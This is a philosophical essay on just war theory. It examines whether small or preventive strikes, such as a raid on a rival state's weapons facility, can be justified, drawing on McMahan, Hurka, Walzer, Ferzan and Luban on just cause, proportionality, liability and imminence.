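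A looser standard for limited force faces the same problem. If the shooting of two fishermen is an independent just cause for a small strike, and conditional causes can then count too, the fishermen's government might bomb the rival's weapons facility and count disarmament as a benefit, though the facility had nothing to do with the shooting. Anyone who accepts lesser causes for smaller force has to prevent those causes from allowing states to pursue unrelated aims.

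McMahan does not need Hurka's threshold to rule out destroying a state's facility over an unrelated wrong, such as shooting at a fishing boat, because he has a stricter view of liability. He requires the people attacked to be responsible for a wrong connected with the attack's particular aim. In *Liability and Just Cause* (2007), his reply to McMahan, Hurka rejects this requirement. He argues that a state which has given an independent just cause may also be disarmed, or made an example of to deter others, even if it has no specific liability connected with those aims.

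Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 illustrates the difference between Hurka and McMahan, which can be narrow. Hurka holds that the invasion provided an independent just cause, which then made disarming Iraq a legitimate aim. McMahan would ask whether Iraq had made itself liable to disarmament specifically. He thinks aggression often makes a state liable to both defensive and preventive attack, so he may well reach the same answer. They are more likely to disagree when a state's earlier wrong reveals little about how it would use its weapons.

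McMahan and Hurka also disagree about soldiers. McMahan thinks a soldier is liable only if he shares responsibility for the wrong. Hurka replies that soldiers, by enlisting, freely give up their right not to be killed by enemy combatants in a war between their states. He compares them to boxers, who permit each other to do in the ring what would be assault outside it. He recognises that the comparison fits volunteers better than conscripts. It also fits war better than a surprise raid, because guards at a weapons facility may have accepted the risk of death in a declared war, but it is less clear that they agreed to be bombed in peacetime. If they did not, Hurka's argument for permitting their killing is weaker for a small strike than for a war.

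### Different meanings of "just cause"

Some of the disagreement is about what "just cause" means. Steinhoff points out that Vitoria used the term for a wrong received, while McMahan and Kamm use it for an aim. Other writers mean a list of wrongs grave enough to justify killing in principle. Steinhoff makes proportionality part of just cause, and treats last resort and prospects of success as parts of proportionality. He finds support in Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who held that a just cause must be proportionate to the losses a war would bring.

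Steinhoff illustrates his use of "just cause" with a woman whose attacker will destroy her arm unless she stops him. If only killing him would save the arm, she may kill him. If she could save it just as safely by knocking him down, a theorist with a fixed list of causes would still say she has a just cause for killing, because saving an arm can justify killing in principle. Steinhoff says she has a just cause for using force, but not for killing. He similarly distinguishes whether a state has a just cause for some war from whether the war it actually fights has one.

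In McMahan's usage, we have a just cause in the rubbish dump case both for war and for wrecking the bulldozers, but the war would be disproportionate. In Steinhoff's usage, we have a just cause for wrecking the bulldozers but not for a war that would do so much damage. Either way, the war would be wrong and wrecking the bulldozers could be permissible. Brunstetter and Braun's claim that some wrongs justify a strike but not a war is true in Steinhoff's usage, and it doesn't require jus ad vim, which he thinks unnecessary.

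Steinhoff reasonably worries that politicians who hear that they have a just cause will forget the other conditions. But his own use of the term creates a practical problem when the planned force is small, because it combines the question of whether anyone has done wrong with the question of how much damage the response would do. A government planning a one-night raid can easily answer the second question and may think it has answered both.

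McMahan's minimum rests on the premise that war kills, and he deliberately leaves wholly non-violent wars aside. Steinhoff objects that a war can be violent without being lethal, and his objection is more than verbal. By NATO's official account, Serbian forces killed none of its personnel when they resisted its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Steinhoff argues that their resistance might have been justified even if killing was not, because they would have had to justify only the risk of death they imposed.

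Sabotage that destroys equipment in an empty building is an even clearer case, since there is no obvious reason why its cause must be serious enough to justify killing. McMahan could extend his principle by requiring a wrong that makes the owners liable to the harm they would actually suffer, the loss of their equipment. The same standard would then let a less serious wrong justify less force. The sabotage would still need to prevent or correct a wrong, and its planners would have to count the risk that it might provoke a war among its possible harms.

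### A worked example of proportionality

In an invented example, a state's weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance of leading to 100,000 deaths. A strike would reduce the chance to 6 per cent, but it would kill 50 people and carry a 5 per cent risk of a war that kills 200,000.

| | No strike | Strike |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected deaths from the programme | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Deaths in the strike | 0 | 50 |
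| Expected deaths from a resulting war | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total expected deaths | 10,000 | 16,050 |

The strike is expected to save 4,000 lives and cause 10,050 deaths, so it fails. The 50 people killed on the night make almost no difference to the result. For the strike to kill no more people than it saves, expected deaths from war can be no higher than 3,950. The risk of war can therefore be no higher than 3,950 divided by 200,000, or just under 2 per cent. A government would need great confidence in its forecasts to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one.

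If the risk of war were only 1 per cent, the strike's expected death toll would be 2,050 and its expected net saving would be 1,950 lives. The strike might still be wrong if an inspection agreement could reduce the programme's danger from 10 to 8 per cent without killing anyone, since that would save 2,000 expected lives. Hurka treats last resort as this kind of comparison, between the net results of war and those of its alternatives. The strike could therefore pass a proportionality test on its own but fail when compared with inspections.

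The sum also counts every death equally. McMahan separates narrow proportionality, which limits harm to liable people, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to everyone else. Suppose 30 of the 50 people at the site are knowingly preparing a wrongful attack and the other 20 are cleaners and drivers. The 30 may be liable to be killed, but killing the other 20 needs a lesser-evil justification. Many of those who would die in a resulting war would not be liable either. Saving 4,000 expected lives while causing 2,050 deaths is a ratio of less than two to one, and it is doubtful whether that is enough for a lesser-evil justification.

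It is hard to say how much greater the benefit must be. Hurka offers no formula, and it would be a mistake to look for one. *Proportionality and Necessity* suggests that non-absolutist moralities may permit someone to kill an innocent person deliberately to save a hundred or a thousand others, but not to save two. The standard is lower when the deaths are a foreseen side effect, as the cleaners' would be. Hurka also lets a government give its own civilians somewhat more weight than foreign ones, though the extra weight is smaller when the government is killing the foreigners than when it is choosing whom to help.

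Weighting deaths unequally can also support the attacker's case. McMahan notes that a war may kill more people than it saves and still be proportionate if most of the dead were fighting without a just cause. In this example, though, the strike could be proportionate only if a large share of the 200,000 war deaths counted for much less than the deaths prevented, which is unlikely if the war reached cities.

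### Which benefits count, and whose choices

Suppose a government's estimate of 4,000 lives saved included 500 that it expected medical research from the operation to save. Hurka would exclude those 500, because he thinks that a war's benefits to science or the economy cannot help to justify killing, although its harms to them do count against it. The strike would then save 3,500 expected lives, and the break-even risk of war would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

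Hurka allows some economic benefits to count in favour of war. On his view, if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, preventing the economic harm would have been one such benefit. In *Proportionality and Necessity* he suggests that these benefits count when they follow from achieving the just cause, but not when they result only from the means. A lower oil price would have followed from ending Iraq's occupation, whereas a boost to industry from making weapons would come from the means of fighting.

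McMahan no longer accepts, as a general rule, his stricter claim that only goods connected with the just cause count in favour of war. He had argued that an aim that could not justify killing could not help to justify it. He now thinks the claim holds only for harm to people who are liable to be harmed, because they cannot be liable to suffer for the sake of benefits whose absence is not their fault. Benefits unconnected with the just cause may sometimes offset harm to people who are not liable. In one of Kamm's examples, bombing an arms store reduces the local civilians' food supply but also frightens away criminals who would have killed them. It would be odd to count the lost food against the bombing and ignore the lives saved. The 500 lives saved through medical research are a harder case, because the people who benefit from the strike are not the people it harms.

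The 10,000 expected deaths from war, the largest number in the example, depend on what the rival does next. Hurka rejects the extreme view that would let a government assign all responsibility for those deaths to the rival. On that view, another party's wrongful choice removes all of the attacker's responsibility. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause, so NATO could have fought even if it knew that the Soviet Union would respond with nuclear war. Hurka does take seriously the idea that other people's choices can reduce responsibility, since an attacker seems less responsible for the deaths of civilians who volunteer to shield a military target. He considers a narrower view that discounts harm when the victims chose the danger themselves, or when someone else's choice only made existing harm worse. Retaliation fits neither description and starts a new process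 of harm, so on this view the 10,000 deaths would count in full.

The attacker must also establish that its strike had a just cause before it can discount deaths from the rival's military response as the product of the rival's wrongdoing. If the strike had no just cause, the rival was the victim of an unjust attack, and a proportionate military response might be legitimate self-defence.

### Where the verdicts differ

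Permissive and restrictive views about scale agree on most actual strikes. Neither permits a war over the fatal shooting of two fishermen, and both can permit a small, nearly harmless response if it would prevent further shootings. They also agree about hostage rescues such as Entebbe, and about most strikes that carry a high risk of war.

The two standards differ when a strike would kill people in response to a wrong that could not justify killing anyone. If a rival's commandos blow up an unmanned radar station and leave, Brunstetter and Braun may count this as an attack on a military installation and therefore as a just cause for a limited strike. McMahan would not accept a reply expected to kill five soldiers unless the attack threatened something more serious or belonged to a larger set of wrongs. Here the single standard is more plausible, because the reply's small scale by the standards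 of war does not make the soldiers' deaths any less serious. The looser standard has a better case when the reply is sabotage that endangers nobody, but a single standard can also allow such sabotage if it matches the seriousness of the wrong required to the harm the reply would do.

This disagreement matters little for a programme that might kill 100,000 people. A wrong of that size would meet both McMahan's minimum and Hurka's threshold, so a government gains nothing by arguing that its strike is small. It has to show that the people it would attack are already responsible for a wrong, even though the deaths it fears are years away and may never happen.

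## Whether an attack not yet begun can supply a just cause

An old answer is that an attack not yet begun can never supply a just cause. Vitoria, in *The Second Relectio*, his lecture on the law of war, held that war must answer a wrong already done, and that the wrong must be serious enough. He regarded offensive war as a form of punishment, and nobody can deserve punishment for a wrong he has yet to commit. McMahan, in *Aggression and Punishment*, explains why viewing war as punishment seemed natural. Medieval theologians had to reconcile killing in war with Christian teaching, so they used the justification they already accepted for killing within a community, which was that the person killed had done something grave enough to deserve it.

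Vitoria also allowed defence, but he said that a private person may resort to it only "at the very moment of the danger". He held that a state may also avenge wrongs afterwards, partly because enemies who have "done or tried to do a wrong" will try again unless they fear retribution. He even let a state hold an enemy's fortress to deprive the enemy of an opportunity to do harm. So for Vitoria, prevention was a legitimate aim in a war that already had a just cause, as disarmament is for Hurka, but it could not supply that cause.

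One of Vitoria's remarks is harder to reconcile with the rest. He says that if a king fails to redress the wrongs that one of his cities does to another, the injured city may start a war, and that a private person may likewise "begin an attack on his foe" if he has no other way of protecting himself. Vitoria was thinking of enemies who had already done harm and would not stop, but he was conceding that waiting for the next attack is sometimes no defence, and modern advocates of prevention start from the same idea.

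### The Caroline formula and "sufficient threat"

Most later writers treat a just war as defence rather than punishment, so they have to say how early defence may begin. The best-known strict answer comes from a small raid in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that only an extremely urgent threat could excuse such an act. His formula, as the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan quotes it in *Defending Imminence* (2004), was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, some lawyers reserve the term "anticipatory self-defence" for force that meets the requirements of Webster's exchange with the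 British.

Taken literally, Webster's test would rule out almost every first strike by a government, since a cabinet that meets to discuss an attack has had a moment for deliberation. The British operation was small, destroying one boat in one night, but Webster did not apply an easier standard to it.

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks Webster draws the line too late. He would let a state strike first at "the point of sufficient threat", a phrase he admits is vague. It covers a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk. Insults and boastful speeches by political leaders do not count as threats. Neither do the military preparations of an ordinary arms race, unless they break a limit the rivals have agreed on, formally or tacitly.

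Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt moved large forces into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Yet Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, since Nasser would have counted it a great victory to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without fighting. Waiting weakened Israel, because it relied on reservists whom it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt could leave its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely. Walzer compares Israel to a man in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will kill him and is now hunting him, and who may therefore attack the hunter by surprise.

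If Walzer is right about Egypt's intentions, Israel's 1967 strike, the standard example of pre-emption, fails Webster's test. It would also be partly preventive by McMahan's definition, because no Egyptian attack was imminent. But Walzer's standard gives little support to a government that fears its rival's facility. Waiting may well increase the danger, but the rival has shown no intent to injure anyone and is not preparing an attack.

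Walzer rejects any strike that is merely preventive. If we attack while the other side's hostility is only "prospective and imaginary", he writes, we can always be charged with making war on soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". This objection concerns the people who die, so it is hard to see why it should apply only to wars. A bomb wrongs a guard who has threatened nobody just as much in a one-night raid as in an invasion, though the objection does not apply to a strike on an empty building. When Walzer said in 2006 that the arguments against preventive war do not apply to smaller preventive force, he must either have overlooked this argument or have given it up.

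### Whether imminence is only evidence

McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* is the fullest answer to Walzer's charge, and its argument changes direction twice. McMahan begins with conditions in which many people would intuitively accept a preventive war: there is compelling evidence that another state will attack unjustly, defence at the time of the attack would be impossible or much less effective or more costly, and peaceful means have failed or will fail.

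He then points out that all defence is preventive. A man being beaten cannot defend himself against the blows that have already landed, only against the next one. If a state defends itself against an invasion to prevent further harm, then preventing future aggression looks like the same type of aim, and so like a just cause.

McMahan first suggests that an actual or imminent attack adds evidence that the feared harm will occur. Someone raising a knife will very probably stab, whereas someone who merely dislikes you probably never will. On this view, a typical preventive war has a just cause but fails the conditions of necessity and proportionality, because nobody can show that the feared attack is likely enough.

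Evidence does not always improve as an attack gets closer. An attacker may be incompetent, change his mind halfway through, or suddenly fall ill. McMahan's Paralysis Case shows that a more distant attack can be more certain. An illness will leave you completely but temporarily paralysed, starting in about a week. A long-time enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to an accomplice, and you find a diary in which he has worked out the details and written that the prospect of punishment won't deter him. He persuades the police that your illness has made you delusional. You cannot hide, because only one hospital has the equipment to keep you alive. McMahan thinks it is permissible to kill him now if that is the only way to survive.

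Suppose you have a 95 per cent chance of dying if you wait, while a man facing a clumsy drunk with a bottle has a 10 per cent chance of dying. The law of self-defence allows the man to use force but requires you to wait.

McMahan sees two good reasons for that law. The police and the courts are supposed to deal with threats that leave time to call them, and a person who has not yet attacked may change his mind. In the Paralysis Case, the police have already failed and the would-be attacker is unlikely to change his mind. So the case gives no reason to repeal the law, but it suggests that imminence is not always morally necessary.

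### Dangerous but innocent

The argument so far has been only about what the defender needs. McMahan next asks what the target has done, and the case for prevention nearly fails on that question.

He compares prevention with punishment. Even if we became convinced that prison's only purpose was to protect people from future crimes, we would still think it unjust to imprison someone who had committed no crime, however dangerous he seemed. Even conspiracy laws respect this principle, because they make certain preparations an offence instead of letting courts punish people on a prediction alone.

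In McMahan's Future Killer Case, scientists discover a rare combination of genes that gives its carriers a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, even with the best treatment. A five-year-old boy has the genes. He torments animals and bullies other children, but he has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep him away from others for life if nothing less would work. McMahan says that this would be more like quarantine than punishment. The boy has done nothing to lose his rights, so we would be overriding them to protect others, and we would owe him compensation and as normal and happy a life as we could arrange. We would not be justified in killing him simply because killing was slightly surer than confinement.

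A very high probability of future wrongdoing therefore does not make anyone liable now. At most it supplies a lesser-evil justification, and the same would be true of a raid on the facility if the people inside had done nothing wrong. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to admit that it had wronged the people it killed and offer their families compensation, as we would owe compensation to the boy. Governments that carry out preventive strikes generally talk as if their targets had forfeited any claim to compensation, which is a different justification and needs different evidence.

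So far, McMahan's argument seems to lead back to Walzer's conclusion. If preventive war always targets people who are not yet responsible for any threat, it has no just cause.

### Three ways to become liable early

McMahan rejects the traditional test of liability, under which a person is a legitimate target only while he actively poses a threat, so nobody can ever be liable to preventive attack. McMahan's test is whether the person is morally responsible for an unjust threat, and he thinks someone can be responsible before attacking.

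One way to become liable to preventive force is to commit an offence now that contributes to a later threat. McMahan imagines a violent, jealous husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave for a year's military service in two days. She reasonably believes that he may kill her before he goes. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but the captivity makes him liable to some defensive force and makes a lethal attack easier and more likely. McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep, because killing him is proportionate to the captivity and the threat to her life taken together. If his only offence were cheating on his taxes, he would not be liable to preventive force, because tax fraud neither justifies defensive violence nor contributes to the danger.

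McMahan applies this to Egypt's closing of the Straits in 1967, which he says was arguably a belligerent act that violated Israel's rights, too minor to justify a war by itself but connected with a larger threat. He adds that if Iraq had possessed a formidable arsenal of banned weapons in 2003, keeping it would have broken the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, and the weapons would have been both evidence of a future attack and a means of carrying it out.

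The Iraqi example is weaker than the domestic one. Holding a woman captive is plainly a serious wrong even if no further violence follows, whereas possessing banned weapons is serious mainly because of what the owner might do with them. If the future danger is what makes the breach grave enough to justify force, the breach is not an independent offence that makes the state liable to prevention. McMahan could answer that a state wrongfully exposes others to risk as soon as it breaks a promise to disarm, and this seems right. This answer gives treaties a moral importance that they would not have if only the size of the danger mattered. The government worried about its rival's facility would have a better case if the rival had agreed not to build it.

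McMahan's second ground of liability is planning. The enemy in the Paralysis Case has already begun a series of acts that he intends to end in murder, while the boy in the Future Killer Case has not begun any such acts. McMahan places Osirak roughly in the planning category.

A written plan of attack is weaker evidence of intent when it comes from an army than when it comes from a murderer's diary, because armies routinely plan for wars they do not expect to fight. After the Six Day War, Israel published captured Egyptian plans for an invasion of the Negev. Walzer thinks they were probably plans for a counter-attack, or for a first strike at some later time. If every such document counted as the opening stage of an attack, a government and most of its neighbours could find grounds for preventive war against each other. To establish liability, a government would have to show that its rival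 had adopted the plan and begun to carry it out.

### Does aggression need an act?

Ferzan would disagree with much of this. She noticed that the Bush administration's argument for invading Iraq resembled one that some criminal lawyers make in defense of battered women who kill their sleeping husbands. In both, the defender claims that the harm is inevitable and that waiting until it is imminent would be fatal. The lawyers conclude that imminence is only a rough sign of necessity, and that we should not require it when the need to act is otherwise clear.

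Ferzan replies that need alone does not make an act self-defence. A shipwrecked sailor may need to push another off a plank that can carry only one of them, but the man he drowns was not attacking him. On her account, self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression. She treats imminence as the "actus reus" of aggression (the criminal-law term for the outward act that a crime requires), so without it there is only a potential threat.

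She also explains why it matters whether an act is justified or only excused. We might excuse a battered woman because years of abuse had affected her judgement. But if she was justified, other people may help her and her husband may not fight back. Likewise, if the raid on the facility were justified self-defence, the rival's air-defence crews would have no right to fire at the bombers. That is very hard to believe when the rival has attacked nobody and has no plan to.

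Ferzan is right that the target must have done more than become dangerous, but it does not follow that the danger must be near in time. Suppose a man hides a bomb in a school, sets it to explode in a year, and is about to sail away with the only code that will disarm it. The police may surely use force to stop him leaving, even though the explosion is not imminent, because his aggressive act is already complete. If that act is enough to make the threat imminent in Ferzan's sense, then imminence no longer has much to do with time, and the enemy in the Paralysis Case, who has drawn up his plan and recruited a confederate, is at least a borderline aggressor.

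McMahan's case of the captive wife is a more direct challenge. He cites Ferzan's article for the argument that captivity is itself an ongoing attack and can justify a lethal response without appeal to future violence. That explanation works when the captivity has no end in sight, but not when it lasts two days. Anyone who thinks that the wife may kill her husband in the two-day case must give the later threat some weight, even though it is not imminent. The simplest reading of these cases is that an aggressor must have acted before force is justified, and that the nearness of the harm is usually good evidence of how far he will go.

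### Intention alone

McMahan's third ground of liability requires no act. In another version of the Paralysis Case, your enemy makes no plans but decides to kill you once you are paralysed. He tells you so because he wants you to know who has defeated you, and you are certain that he is not bluffing. McMahan thinks that you may kill him if you have no other reliable way to survive, and that you would not be wronging him as we would wrong the boy. By forming the intention, your enemy has become responsible for a greatly increased risk to your life. According to McMahan, the announcement matters only as evidence of that intention.

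This view is unorthodox, as McMahan says. The law does not punish intention alone, and Walzer requires active preparation as well as a manifest intent. The example also does not isolate intention, because telling someone that you will kill him is itself a wrong and may affect our reaction, even if McMahan thinks it shouldn't.

Suppose your enemy has told nobody of his decision, and you learn of it from what McMahan calls an "intentionometer", a machine that infallibly detects intentions and measures their strength. McMahan thinks that such a machine would profoundly change the moral and legal status of preventive defence. It would remove most doubts about evidence. But your enemy would still have to get a weapon, travel to the hospital and go through with it, and at each stage he could stop without having anything to undo. Many people would hesitate to kill him on the basis of the reading.

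McMahan can reply that an attacker with his arm raised can also stop, so the difference is again only one of probability. But the Future Killer Case was supposed to show that probability does not settle liability. Your enemy, unlike the boy, has made a choice. This makes it plausible that he has lost some of his protection, though it is less clear that he has lost all of it. If the police could lock him up until you recovered, few people would think that they wronged him, even though they would wrong someone they locked up merely for having the boy's genes. A modest version of McMahan's view would hold that intention makes a person liable to be confined or disarmed, but that liability to be killed normally requires an act.

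The modest version would matter for small operations. If a government had firmly decided to launch an unjust attack in three years, its intention might make it liable to have its equipment destroyed but not to have its engineers killed. This assumes that we can speak of a government's intention as we speak of a person's, which is doubtful.

### Why just preventive wars would be rare

McMahan argues that preventive war can be just, but that governments will hardly ever be in a position to fight a just one, because intentions are private and the evidence for them is nearly always disputable. His examples about individuals avoid this difficulty by supplying diaries, overheard conversations and genetic tests. A state's future conduct is harder to predict because it depends on many officials who want different things and face conflicting pressures. To illustrate this, he suggests checking how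 many of last year's newspaper predictions about the behaviour of states came true.

A second difficulty is that a preventive war would mostly kill people who had no part in planning the attack, even if the planners were liable. McMahan concludes that the war would usually also need a lesser-evil justification, which would require the consequences of not fighting to be disastrous when judged impartially. He also thinks that each preventive war, and each attempt to justify one, weakens respect for the rules that restrain other states.

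These reasons do not all apply equally to a small strike. The problem of innocent victims becomes less serious as fewer people are put at risk, and sabotage that endangers nobody avoids it. The one actual preventive attack McMahan defends, the raid on Osirak, was a single air strike, which may be significant. But a government needs the same forecast to bomb one building as to invade. Although a smaller operation does less harm if the forecast is wrong, it doesn't make the forecast any more likely to be right. If the government doesn't know whether its rival will ever attack, it doesn't know whether the strike will prevent anything.

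### A permission that every state could use

McMahan's cases concern single decisions. The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if states adopted a general rule. He reduces the argument for preventive war to two claims: a state's security is worth defending, and fighting now is better than fighting later. He accepts that both are sometimes true. But he judges a moral rule by how well it would work if states mostly followed it, and he thinks that a rule permitting war whenever these two claims held would work very badly. (He assumes only that states would mostly follow the rule, because if they always did, the best rule would probably be pacifism.)

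One reason is that the rule would permit a great many wars. During the Cold War it would have justified a first strike by either superpower whenever it had a temporary military advantage. Luban notes that even Henry Kissinger warned, before the invasion of Iraq, against making prevention a principle available to every nation. Kissinger's example was India and Pakistan, and Luban adds Ethiopia and Eritrea, North Korea and Japan, and other hostile pairs. In a note, Luban credits McMahan with the point that many of these wars could still fail the tests of necessity and proportionality.

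The rule would also apply to the cases people judge worst. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and frightened people are seldom rational about them. Even the threatening state's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years. Once the preventive war has begun, nobody will find out whether the attack would have come.

The rule also makes rivals more dangerous to each other. If my rival may attack me on the basis of a calculation I cannot predict, I have a reason to attack first. He knows this, which gives him a reason to attack first too. Luban borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which I may have to shoot you in self-defence to stop you shooting me in self-defence. Finally, dishonest governments could exaggerate threats. Luban gives this objection less weight because the first three apply even to governments acting in good faith.

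These reasons reflect a worry that he takes from Walzer. States constantly start weapons programmes, form alliances and move troops. Such decisions are part of ordinary politics when only an imminent attack can justify war, but under the general rule any of them could become a reason for war.

The philosopher Randall Dipert disputes this prediction. He claims that simulations in game theory refute the common argument that allowing all nations to fight preventive wars would lead to more wars. A simulation can show that this result is not inevitable, since states might arm less if they knew that arming could provoke an attack. But much depends on what the players know and how accurately they calculate, and Luban's second reason is that real governments are poorly informed and calculate badly. Luban concedes that nobody can test the prediction by experiment. He relies on history, above all on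 the devastation of twentieth-century Europe, where states went to war much as the general rule would have allowed.

Under McMahan's test, a state that claims a right to preventive force must accept the same right when other states claim it against that state. In 2003 the Bush administration justified war with Iraq mainly by citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive wars and its hostile rhetoric. Critics immediately replied that the United States also had such weapons, had recently fought aggressive wars and was making louder threats than anyone. No American official would have agreed that Iraq, Iran or North Korea therefore had a right to attack the United States.

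The administration could have answered that only unjust threats count and that its own threats were just. McMahan agrees that only unjust threats count but thinks American history makes the second claim untenable. Citizens of nearly every country also believe their own threats are just, so a rule limited to unjust threats would restrain very few governments in practice. McMahan acknowledges that an argument of Luban's complicates the test. Luban argues that moral principles apply equally to all persons because persons are moral equals, and that it isn't obvious that states are.

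### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban rejects the general rule but accepts a restricted one. Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War by attacking Nazi Germany before it finished rearming, perhaps as early as 1935. Luban does not infer that states should attack every rival that arms. Germany was different because Hitler had glorified violence from the start of his career and was visibly acting on his beliefs.

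So Luban permits preventive war against rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence that matches the ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten others. He thinks an attack by such a state is imminent in probability, even if not in time. He adds that only the likely victim may act. In his view, Iraqi weapons might have justified a preventive war by Iran or Israel, but not by the United States or Britain, which Iraq was unlikely to attack. He would extend the exception to a state that was likely to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. He excludes threats to a country's prosperity, since otherwise Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor.

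Luban shows that if imminence is defined by probability instead of time, a small yearly risk can count as imminent when it is combined over enough years. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If an attack counts as imminent once its probability reaches 80 per cent, a 10 per cent chance each year meets that threshold over a little more than fifteen years. Almost any lasting rivalry would then contain an "imminent" attack. Luban replies that if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the enemy probably does not currently intend to attack, and the total rises only because circumstances may change. He therefore requires evidence about the enemy's record, policies and probable intentions, and does not let a government reach the threshold by combining yearly risks.

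The philosopher Henry Shue (2005) describes Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. That is fair to the extent that both allow war before an attack is close in time. But Luban's rule that only the likely victim may act excludes most of the case for invading Iraq, and his four features exclude most of the rivals a frightened government might want to attack.

The exception is also easier to reconcile with McMahan's account of liability than it first appears. A rogue state's leaders have committed earlier wrongs and are building up their forces for aggressive purposes, so they may well be liable because of a present offence or planning. If Luban relied on probability alone, the state would be in the position of the boy with the dangerous genes. Much the same states meet Walzer's condition for preventive force short of war. None of this applies to a rival that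 has harmed nobody. Most doubtful cases lie between these two, and in those cases the government that fears the rival will usually decide whether to call it a rogue state.

### Confining the permission to small strikes

A defender of limited force might accept everything Luban says about preventive war and propose a narrower rule that allows states to use preventive force only in small operations. Luban objects to the general rule because of the bloodshed it would cause, so a less bloody rule should be considered separately.

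The small scale of the strike does answer part of Luban's argument. His point about poor judgement is less alarming if mistakes do little harm and attackers can repair them. A government that wrongly wrecks an unoccupied laboratory can apologise and pay for a new one, whereas one that wrongly invades another country may kill hundreds of thousands of people.

Coady worried that any looser standard would increase the number of occasions for using force, and the narrower rule does worse on this point. If twenty hostile pairs of states each produced two preventive strikes in a generation, and each strike carried a one-in-twenty risk of war, we should expect two wars. The states that suffered from them might not be those that had judged the original strikes worth the risk. A dishonest government would also find permission for small strikes easier to abuse, because it has to persuade its public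 before an invasion but can bomb a building overnight and explain the strike the next day.

Schelling's problem would remain too. A state that expected a raid on its facility would have reason to attack its rival's airfields first, and under the proposed rule it could call that attack limited and preventive as well. Or it might build its next facility deep underground and in secret, which would make its intentions harder to judge. The worry that ordinary politics could become a reason for force is also greater for small strikes than for wars, because a government could make occasional sabotage its normal response to a rival's research.

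A stricter version could keep Luban's other limits and add a limit on size. A state could then use preventive force only against a regime with a record of aggression, only if that regime was likely to attack it, and only in an operation that endangered few or no people. This rule would permit much less force than the general rule. However, it would be appealing mainly because of its conditions on the target's conduct, and a war would have to meet those conditions too.

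McMahan's consistency test is hard for even this version to pass. Suppose a government bombs its rival's facility, kills twenty people and describes the raid as a proportionate response to a future danger. The rival, citing the raid as proof of aggression, then bombs a laboratory in the first government's country and also kills twenty people. If the first government would call the second raid an act of war, it does not believe that small preventive strikes belong in a separate moral category, at least when it is the target.

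## Reasoning about states as if they were persons

The examples that make early force look acceptable are nearly all about individuals. One man plans to murder an enemy who will soon be paralysed, another holds his wife captive, and most people side with the victim who acts first. A government that wants to bomb a rival's facility needs another premise before it can appeal to those reactions. Its argument would be:

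1. A person may use proportionate force against someone who is preparing to kill him, if nothing else will stop the killing.
2. States stand to one another as persons do.
3. So a state may use proportionate force against another state that is preparing to attack it, if nothing else will stop the attack.

This inference is the state-as-person analogy. Its other name, the domestic analogy, comes from the international relations scholar Hedley Bull.

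Suppose your neighbour is assembling a bomb in his cellar. He has told you he means to blow up your house with it, the police won't come, and you have nowhere else to live. Most people would say you may break in and smash the bomb, and may hurt your neighbour if he tries to stop you. If the houses are two countries and the cellar is the facility, there seems to be a case for the raid.

The substitution is slightly misleading, because the neighbour has a murderous plan and the rival in the opening example has none. Even if states were just like persons, the analogy would not justify that raid. To test the analogy more fairly, we can suppose that the rival's leaders do plan to use what the facility makes in an unjust attack.

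### The legalist paradigm

Walzer gave the analogy its best-known form in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He compares aggression between states to armed robbery or murder. On his account, states resemble individuals in a society, except that they have no police and every conflict threatens the whole society of states with collapse.

Walzer calls the resulting theory the legalist paradigm. On this theory, independent states form a society whose law gives each state rights, above all to its territory and political sovereignty. A state that uses force against those rights, or imminently threatens to, commits the crime of aggression, and only aggression can justify war. The victim may defend itself, other states may help enforce the law, and they may punish the aggressor once they have beaten it.

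Under the legalist paradigm, the raid itself would be the crime, because the raiders would be the first to use force. Walzer considered this too restrictive and revised the paradigm to permit force at the point of sufficient threat. A writer can therefore accept the analogy between states and persons and still reject most early force, depending largely on which features of domestic life they apply to states.

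The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji argues that the UN Charter gives states the defensive rights that individuals have in a society where a sovereign monopolises legitimate violence. The Charter therefore prohibits wars to eliminate distant threats, however unjust those threats are. A person in such a society may not attack a neighbour over a distant threat either, but he can call the police.

### One mind or many

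When a neighbour kills you with a bomb, one person decides to do it, builds the bomb and sets it off, but in a state different people do these things, and they may disagree. McMahan gives this as a reason why forecasts about states are so unreliable. A more basic problem is that a state may have no single intention to discover.

Suppose the rival's president wants a weapon as a deterrent, the head of the army wants to use it, and the finance minister hopes to trade it away for loans. Even a perfect detector of intentions would give a different reading for each of them. A foreign government that says "they intend to destroy us" may be describing only what the head of the army wants. All three officials may also have left office by the time the weapon is ready.

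Even when each official is likely to support an attack, the state may be unlikely to launch one. If an attack needed the consent of four people, and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of giving it, the chance of all four consenting would be only about 24 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, but a government can't work it out from knowing only that the president is keen.

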